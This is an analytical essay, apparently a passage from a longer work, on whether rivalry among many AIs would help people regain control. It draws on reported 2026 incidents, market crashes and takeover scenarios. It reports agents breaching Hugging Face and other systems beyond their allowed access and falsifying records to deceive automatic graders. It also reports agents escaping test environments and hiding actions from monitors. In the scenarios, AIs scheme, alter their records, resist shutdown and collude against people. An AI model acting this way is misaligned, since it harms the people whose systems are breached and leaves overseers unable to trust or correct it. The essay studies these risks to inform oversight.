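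Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity on its internal network, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this publicly on July 21.

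Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff traced an alarm to agents using a message board during a test, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI had far more information about the agents than Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face had suffered the damage and had strong reason to treat it as an attack. This gives some support to the idea that a divided world is better at exposing AIs' misconduct. However, Hugging Face was a victim defending itself, not a rival looking for faults in OpenAI's models. Its disclosure was useful because OpenAI's managers wanted to stop the agents and were able to.

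Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could shut the agents down without anyone else's agreement. It began stopping the tests within hours of investigating the alarm. By July 23 it had shut down all known work by the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. It ended all training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more saved version it had overlooked from the same family.

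The 1,200 agents had one owner, so only that owner had to agree to the shutdown. If 1,200 companies had each been running one agent, it would have taken 1,200 decisions. How hard it is to stop AIs therefore depends less on how many there are than on how many parties can keep one running. Even so, a single owner with full legal authority and plenty of staff needed more than a week to find all the versions it wanted to stop.

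### No one to speak for the swarm

An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] organised much of the research into cheating. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents they picked at random had received work that originated with it. It would have been the obvious agent to approach if Hugging Face had wanted to negotiate on July 11, but by then its share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent and other coordinators had become more important.

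A coordinator's promise would have bound only some of the agents. The agents had developed words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent asked the group to hold while it prepared its next step, and the group did. Another agent complained that a peer was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

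Many of the agents' runs had also ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. A bargain struck the day before would have lost its main signatories. Agents sometimes handed their work to a successor, as the founder of the board did to PHASEONE[big], but the successor might not consider itself bound by its predecessor's promises.

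Checking whether agents had kept a bargain would have been difficult too. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Those that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the automatic marking system, not people. The investigators might have missed a more careful deception. They had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it.

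AIs that ran the world would probably be better organised than agents stuck on an exam. They might last for years, keep reliable records and have leaders able to punish those who broke an agreement. These traits would make them easier to bargain with by making them more like a single power. A looser group would leave people with more agents to approach and less reason to trust any agreement.

A loose group may also be easier to influence. OpenAI found that agents often accepted goals that other agents passed to them, even when this led to behaviour they had not intended. People who could post on the agents' message board might be able to turn some of them away from an attack without reaching an agreement, but a hostile AI could recruit agents in the same way.

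### Stopping alone

The attack led OpenAI to slow down its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

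In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, though OpenAI did not announce it until October 23. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. Some reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before resuming training.

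The pause therefore did some good, but it bound only OpenAI, which decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. On October 22, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

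A company might accept falling 11 days behind its competitors to avoid another embarrassing incident, but if it paused for a year, it could lose its place among the leaders. Ten companies that each paused for 11 days at different times would hardly slow the field.

### The accord and the channel

On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but the government cannot enforce it.

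*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that voluntary commitments can nonetheless gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might one day hold a company to a standard that most of its competitors had accepted. This would work slowly, and only while courts could still enforce judgments against the companies.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a December 3 meeting, reports that the signatories have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened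 in July. Better controls could make a shutdown quicker, but none of these commitments requires a company to stop or slow down when a competitor does.

The United States and China reached a separate agreement during President Xi's visit to Washington in September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

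A channel like this lets one government warn another, but it does not commit either to act on the warning. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent's aims for the November talks in Shenzhen included sharing good methods of testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. Establishing the direct channel was still an aim two months after the governments had announced it.

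The November meeting came closer to setting a limit. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Humans could then be involved in every decision but have little influence on the outcome.

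Fewer parties would have to agree to a stop if governments acted for their companies. If the American and Chinese governments could each stop every advanced AI project in their own country, and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of both agreeing would be 81 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for ten separate parties. A law would also remove the need for every company's consent, because a majority of legislators can bind a company that objects. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so each American company still decides for itself.

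### Copies nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock away its model in July because it had the weights on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. These developers can delete their own copies and ask others to do the same, but they have no list of who has a copy and cannot switch those copies off. Users can also weaken a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further.

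If 1,000 people each have a copy of a dangerous model, and each is 99.9 per cent likely to delete it when asked, the chance that every copy is deleted is only about 37 per cent. One surviving copy is enough to make thousands more. Once such a model has spread widely, trying to stop it by asking people to delete it is almost hopeless. The realistic alternatives are to limit access to the chips it needs or to build defences against it, as Hugging Face had to do.

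Openly available models are usually less capable than the best private ones, so the danger depends partly on how far behind they are. In its account of the July attack, OpenAI predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. The company has some interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide, but if it is right, the next such attack may come from agents with no single owner.

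The lag also limits what a pause can achieve. Suppose open models are six months behind the leading private models. If private developers pause for six months and open developers do not, by the end anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as the leading private models. The pause would still allow six months to prepare defences. But a further pause would need the open developers to agree too, and nobody could withdraw the models they had already released.

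Open weights could also help people recover. A dictator who controlled the only powerful AI could stop everyone else from using it, but he could not easily stop people from using another one if millions of them had copies. Opponents could use it to plan, check official claims and negotiate for them with more capable AIs. They would still need computers and electricity to run it, and after a takeover the dictator or the ruling AIs would probably control most of both.

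## Markets and incident timelines: human decisions against machine speed

People who still had something an AI ruler wanted would also need time to use it. An opening, such as a quarrel between two ruling AIs, helps people only if it lasts long enough for those who could use it to notice it, for enough of them to agree on a response, and for that response to take effect.

Suppose that a dozen AIs run the world and their alliances last a week on average. An AI outnumbered by one of these alliances would give people seats on its council in return for a port they still hold. People take 2 days to notice, their legislature takes 90 days to debate and vote, and handing over the port takes 5 days. If an alliance is equally likely to break on any day, the chance that it lasts all 97 days is about one in a million. Even with a new opening every week, people would wait about 20,000 years on average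 for one they could use. Noticing every opening at once would only shorten the wait to about 15,000 years, because nearly all the delay comes from the debate and vote.

The earlier model of recovery, exclusion and catastrophe ignored these delays. In that model, making all three happen ten times as fast left people's chance of recovery unchanged, but this is true only if people can use every opening, however short. Suppose openings last 100 days on average and people still need 97 days to use one. They can use about 38 per cent of openings. If the AIs' affairs ran ten times as fast, openings would come ten times as often but last only 10 days on average, and people could use about one in 16,000. Exclusion and catastrophe would also arrive ten times sooner.

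Some openings would close more slowly, because construction takes time even when AIs think quickly. An AI that lost its main chip plant in a war might need allies until it had built another. People should therefore find it easier to use openings that depend on damaged factories or scarce materials than those that depend on promises between AIs.

### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are the best-documented case of people trying to supervise machines that compete at high speed. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the two federal market regulators published the official account that September, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints its summary. The collapse began in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

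- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its sales to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began unloading contracts they had just bought. The extra trading made the fund's program sell faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.
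- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.
- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.
- **About 3:00.** Most individual shares, some of which had changed hands for a penny or for $100,000, were back at sensible prices.

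A rule written earlier triggered the five-second pause automatically. People were much less effective during the crash itself. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm could afford to lose and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only a few of their usual shares because trading had risen nearly tenfold.

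People did better after the market closed. The exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40 p.m. They could do this because they had complete records and still controlled the market. After a war between AIs, the deaths could not be reversed, and people might no longer control anything.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

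Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its own software. Knight needed no other company's consent to switch the software off, so the case separates the problem of noticing and acting from the problem of getting companies to agree.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without recognising that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

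Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. When the market opened, senior employees saw unusual holdings building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a system from the market. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed that limit.

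### One authority over every competitor

On the day of the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange could already slow trading in a share by switching it from automatic trading to a manual auction. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told senators that some people thought orders had moved to the faster exchanges, making the shortage of buyers worse, while others thought the slower auction had attracted buyers.

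Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, called in the heads of six markets the following Monday. On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules that the exchanges had proposed. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, so an exchange could no longer win business by staying open. The SEC later approved a replacement that keeps trades within a moving band of prices (Retirement Income Journal, *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*).

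A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote that report about their own rules, but an independent study partly supports its conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed but that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

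Halts can also backfire, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts in 2016 and suspended them after four days, when critics blamed them for panic selling, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* found no such rush in the United States in 2020, where traders tended to hold back just before a halt. A similar rush among rival AIs could be deadly, since an AI that expected a freeze on troop movements in an hour would have reason to move its troops now.

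The American trading halts gave people time to think because one authority could impose them on every competitor. No authority has comparable power over rival states, and after an AI takeover no human authority would have it over rival AIs. An authority that could reliably halt every powerful AI would also be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. People in a multipolar world might therefore need something close to a unipolar institution, under their own control, to make chances to recover last long enough to use.

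### Finding out months later

In 2026, AI companies took months to discover some of what their own agents had done. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. Three of Anthropic's models had also broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

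| | OpenAI and the Medicare site | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | June 18 | April |
| The company found it | By August 12 | July 24 |
| The company told the victim | September 10 | July 27 |
| The public heard | September 23 | July 30 |

OpenAI emailed an Australian government agency 84 days after the Medicare breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent about the last 29 of those days "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where government staff saw it almost 36 hours later. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that government staff confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the site offline the same day. The prime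 minister's office did not hear of the breach until September 19.

Unlike in the port example, nearly all the delay here was in noticing the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email. One agency could close its own website without a vote, but changing the rules for everyone takes longer, and the Australian government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

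Anthropic moved faster once it was looking, but it started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor its victims had noticed the breaches before, according to *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary). Having several AI companies did help people here, since one company's disclosure prompted a competitor to check its own models. But both companies wanted to find the breaches, and Anthropic's models were not trying to hide, because they had been told they were in a simulation. If AIs concealed their conflicts with each other, people would probably take longer to notice a chance to intervene.

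### Why rivals hand decisions to machines

Rivals may hand decisions to machines even when all of them would prefer to keep people in charge. Suppose two hostile states each have eight minutes between detecting a missile and its arrival. A person needs ten minutes to confirm the attack and approve a reply, while a machine takes a few seconds. Each state values the outcome at 10 points if both rely on people, but only 5 if both rely on machines, because a false alarm could start a war before anyone could stop it. If only one relies on a machine, it gains a military advantage and values the outcome at 12, while the other values it at 2. Each state does better with the machine whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 points.

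A state can also hand decisions to machines gradually while keeping a person formally in charge. An officer with 30 seconds to check a recommendation based on thousands of sensor readings can do little but approve it. Kitsch Liao warned about this kind of reliance on machines. The danger grows if the machines tend to escalate, as language models sometimes have in simulated crises.

Competition does not explain every such decision. The fund that helped set off the Flash Crash had made a similar sale before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion. On May 6, though no rival forced it to, the fund chose a program that ignored both price and time, and finished selling in 20 minutes.

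Misaligned AIs would face the same pressure. A large AI that reasons carefully may be too slow to control a battle, so it might leave the fighting to simpler, faster programs. Those programs could start a war that none of the ruling AIs wanted. The damage might give people a chance to regain control, but they would have had no chance to prevent the war.

### Rules set in advance

People can agree on a response before the chance to use it arises. The exchanges and the SEC took five weeks to settle the rule for halting trading in shares, but computers could then apply it immediately, as often as necessary.

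Where the rivals are human-directed, governments could order their AIs to follow such rules, for instance by freezing all troop movements for a day after any unexplained attack. The main difficulty is foreseeing which conditions should trigger a halt. The United States already had a rule for halting the whole market in 2010, but the Flash Crash did not trigger it because the Dow Jones index had fallen only 9.16 per cent from the previous day's close. Rules also need rehearsal. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening after a full-day halt.

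Misaligned rival AIs would not take orders from people, but people could commit in advance to their own decisions. In the port example, the legislature could vote now to hand the port to the first AI that granted people council seats. That would cut the total delay from 97 days to 7 and let people use about 37 per cent of openings. But two AIs could fake a quarrel to get the port, so people would need to receive real power before handing the port over.

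### Fast AIs of people's own

AIs could shorten the time it takes to notice an incident. By October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by other models. Automatic defences can also act quickly. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, PyPI's security systems removed it in about an hour, although it had already run on 15 computers.

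A government that still directed its AIs could let them negotiate within fixed limits, for example by allowing an AI to lend the port for a month but not to give it away. Knight's experience suggests that the limit has to stop the AI automatically, because displaying a number on a screen doesn't help if nobody can react in time. People would also need some reason to think their AI did not share its rivals' blind spots.

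After a takeover by misaligned AIs, people might have only an old, openly available model and whatever computers the ruling AIs had overlooked. The model could still watch for signs of conflict among the ruling AIs and draft offers, but it would probably be slower than they are. People could instead ask one of the ruling AIs to act for them. It would be fast enough, but they would then depend on an AI with its own aims.

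### Slow zones

Rivals could also agree on slow zones, meaning kinds of decisions that nobody may make faster than people can follow. For example, they might require two days' notice before anyone changed an alliance or moved an army. Each would give up some speed to be safer from the others' mistakes.

Human-directed rivals have the better chance of making slow zones work, since their leaders want time to think. They would still have to catch cheats without a regulator above them. Satellites can show whether a fleet has left port but not whether a person or a machine decided to send it, so slow zones would be easier to enforce for movements than for decisions. The understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military decisions sets no minimum time for making them.

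Misaligned AIs might want slow zones too, to keep their own fast programs from starting wars, but they would choose a delay that suited them. A five-second pause was enough to steady a market of trading programs, though a parliament could not act in that time. People would have to bargain for a longer delay while the AIs still wanted something from them.

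## Scenarios, war games and expert surveys

The crashes and break-ins described so far lasted from minutes to months, and people were still in charge when they ended. Researchers have used scenarios, war games and expert surveys to explore what rivalry between AIs might lead to over several years, including in cases where people have lost control.

### Two rival AIs and a treaty

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese one, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly trying to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Researchers find signs of this, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the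 story has a different ending for each choice.

In the first ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI system Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 soon advises most senior American officials, and after December 2027 people probably have no real chance of controlling their future.

The world then has two powerful misaligned AIs with somewhat different goals. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. It warns nobody, although if rivalry leads AIs to expose one another, it should do so here. The two AIs agree to support each other against people. Each then tells its own country's generals that the other country is building terrible weapons, and the generals hand over more of their forces. Rivalry between the countries makes people lose power faster, because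 it gives both AIs an excuse to ask for more power.

In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the AIs' own goals, though people think it will want both nations to flourish, and it has no rival. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots store scans of the victims' brains for study or possible revival.

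In the second ending, two committee members vote the other way and OpenBrain slows down. Staff cut off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build models that are easier to monitor. By April 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, which answers to the committee. This outcome depends on the copies being unable to coordinate their answers. Preventing such coordination looks harder now than it did in 2025, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a new message board within days of losing the old one.

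China still has DeepCent-2, which is misaligned. Safer-4 suspects this, and American diplomats warn the Chinese leaders and offer them a set of tests. The Chinese use older models to run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it sabotaged the tests. In this ending an AI does expose its rival, but the warning fails because the Chinese leaders cannot check it and distrust the United States.

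DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, and for a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 will let it replace the Chinese government. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, along with chips that can run nothing else, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace. If two equally strong sides had each replaced 30 per cent of their chips, a side that broke the treaty would be outmatched by 130 to 70, because it would be fighting with 70 per cent of its own strength against the other 30 per cent and all of its rival's.

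In *AI 2027*, China's AI systems sabotage their government's attempts to suppress protests in 2030, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. This is the closest the scenario comes to a recovery. The Chinese people gain the vote because DeepCent-2 betrays their government, not because they play one AI against another. The United States obviously controls the world government that follows, and a tiny circle of people still commands the AIs.

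Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending because it seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the second by asking what, from the same starting point, would most likely leave people in control, so the pair does not represent two equally likely outcomes. They compare guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

### More companies and a similar ending

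*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up written with the same team, adds two American companies only a month behind OpenBrain and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. It keeps the 2027 setting so that readers can compare the two scenarios. The author says 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI when the original came out, but not its median forecast.

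The extra companies help people at first. The US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's aligned model, test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, which leaves the human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, which he can do because the country has another advanced model to use instead. Most countries have no such alternative, and when Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen start using it.

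In this scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, gain control of many weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the last quarter, while people keep the Earth. Elara-3's protection saves people's lives, but it also weakens their side in the bargaining, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is unwilling to risk losing everything. The two misaligned AIs therefore get three-quarters of space, even though they would probably lose a war.

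The three AIs then build another Consensus-1. The author was surprised to arrive at nearly the same ending as before. The author had first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author cannot tell whether the cause was a lack of imagination or something about the world.

The author also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. A world in which several AIs keep changing sides might give people the most chances to recover, but it is the hardest to write about because every change of alliance multiplies the possible next steps. Published scenarios may therefore end with a single ruler more often than real events would.

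### Many AIs of middling power

Alexander had already described a more crowded world in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), drawing on conversations with Kokotajlo and others. CCF stands for Compute-Centric Framework, a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI improves quickly but without sudden leaps. No single model gets far ahead, and people gradually hand the economy to millions of AIs.

In one scenario the AIs are somewhat misaligned, but their goals differ so much that they find it useful to keep markets, laws and some form of government, and people live under the same laws. Alexander compares these people to Native Americans in the present-day United States, who are poor and have little access to power but keep some self-government. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5 per cent chance of working. Even if it did work, people would keep a small share of influence and would not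 regain a large one.

The number of AI factions could depend on how companies adapt their models. Kokotajlo expected between three and ten companies to train large models. If they adapted each model mainly by giving it instructions, its copies would probably share the same values and act as one bloc. A few blocs could settle their affairs by treaty and would not need laws that protect minorities. If companies instead retrained the copies for each job, an AI that ran missile defences might have different values from one that directed traffic. There would then be more factions, and people might find it easier to join a coalition. Kokotajlo thought encouraging such variety might help a little, but only if a long series of assumptions held.

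In another of Alexander's stories, a government or company promises a reward to any misaligned AI that confesses. This gives people a way to correct their mistakes, but it would not work against a single dominant AI. Suppose an AI values a share in a successful takeover at 100 points and thinks the takeover has a 10 per cent chance of success, so that plotting is worth 10 points. If the reward is worth 15 points, the AI should confess as long as it thinks the chance of being paid is more than two-thirds. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of success would want a reward worth more than 90 points, even if it was certain of being paid.

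A confession would let researchers find out what went wrong and recall other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo worried most that people would break their promise, because AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might object to paying. The offer would also have to come early. Alexander expects the struggle between factions to take three or four years, after which the AIs would be too far ahead for people to affect the outcome.

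### When the poles are states

Other writers treat countries as the poles. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and which countries benefit.

| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
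| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome. But their grid lists the same four results in both columns, so it cannot show that centralisation makes any of them more likely. The researchers chose the futures for their impact rather than their probability. The grid also doesn't show how ordinary people fare, because a country can gain power while most of its citizens lose theirs.

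*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay, gives probabilities for different outcomes. It calls an outcome unipolar if one nation can disable every other nation's military with little retaliation and uses this ability to shape the future. An outcome is multipolar if no nation has that ability until at least 2100. It is uncertain whether a balance could last that long. In a RAND model of competing blocs, the blocs converge under some conditions, while under others the gaps between them grow irreversibly.

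The essay gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will try for a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one-quarter for a unipolar attempt and three-quarters for a multipolar one. These estimates make a successful unipolar outcome about 17 per cent likely, a successful multipolar one 25 per cent and catastrophe 58 per cent. About six-sevenths of the catastrophe risk comes from unipolar attempts, mainly because secrecy and haste leave little room for safety work.

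These figures are one person's round guesses, and they support multipolar outcomes only as a way to avoid losing influence. The author counts any world where humanity is disempowered as a catastrophe, however many AIs run it, and does not estimate the chance of recovering from one. The multipolar category also includes a single superintelligence built jointly by the nuclear powers, which Bostrom would probably call a singleton.

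One of the essay's stories does describe a recovery. A country builds superintelligence first and could rule everyone else, but its government gives up that power and grants all people, most of whom had no bargaining power, a roughly equal say in the future. The essay lists the story as multipolar because of how it ends, but rivalry plays no part in the recovery. People regain their influence because a single human-directed power voluntarily gives it to them.

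Close competition could prevent a takeover, making such generosity less necessary. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes that one company has a commanding lead, and acknowledges that a small group would find it harder to act against government and society if several developers remained close competitors.

### Games with human players

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which players recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Players who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

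If real officials behaved the same way, their fear of a unipolar outcome could lead them to give up the time for debate that people need to keep control. A game is weak evidence that they would, because players risk nothing by recommending drastic action. These players were also advising a government that still had its power, whereas a game about recovery would have to begin after the AIs had taken over, with someone playing the AIs. A human in that role could show how people respond to threats and offers, but not what a far more capable AI would think of.

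*AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises, which it says forced more concrete thinking about what might happen. The exercises therefore cannot serve as a separate check on the scenario.

### What experts would have to be asked

Surveys can reach many more people than war games can, but their results depend heavily on the question. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and others in which researchers who had published in leading AI venues collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to automate all human tasks by 2047. That estimate concerns only timing, so it doesn't indicate how many AIs would hold power or whether people could regain it.

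A question about the chance of an AI takeover would not show whether multipolar outcomes are more recoverable either. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, which introduces two posts written with the researcher Sam Clarke, defines a takeover as AIs with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition includes takeovers by one AI or a thousand, whether they last ten years or forever.

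To compare recoverability directly, a survey would need two conditional questions. The first would ask how likely people would be to regain a real share in large decisions within 50 years if a single misaligned AI had taken over. The second would ask the same about ten rival AIs. Another pair of questions could cover AIs that obey a few people. Respondents would have no real cases to consult, so their answers would mostly reflect which arguments they found convincing.

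Many of them would also have read the same arguments. Pavel and colleagues found their 26 interviewees by looking for prominent commentators on AI and geopolitics, and they acknowledge that any blind spots these experts had may have affected the scenarios. If the experts' errors were as correlated as Spiro says human forecasters' errors usually are, averaging 26 of their estimates would be about as reliable as averaging three to seven independent ones.

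The scenarios have even more in common. Kokotajlo contributed to Alexander's stories in 2023, wrote *AI 2027* with him in 2025 and helped choose the events of the 2026 follow-up. Its author says the idea of Consensus-1 came from the earlier work. The three endings in which rival AIs replace themselves with a joint successor are therefore closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.
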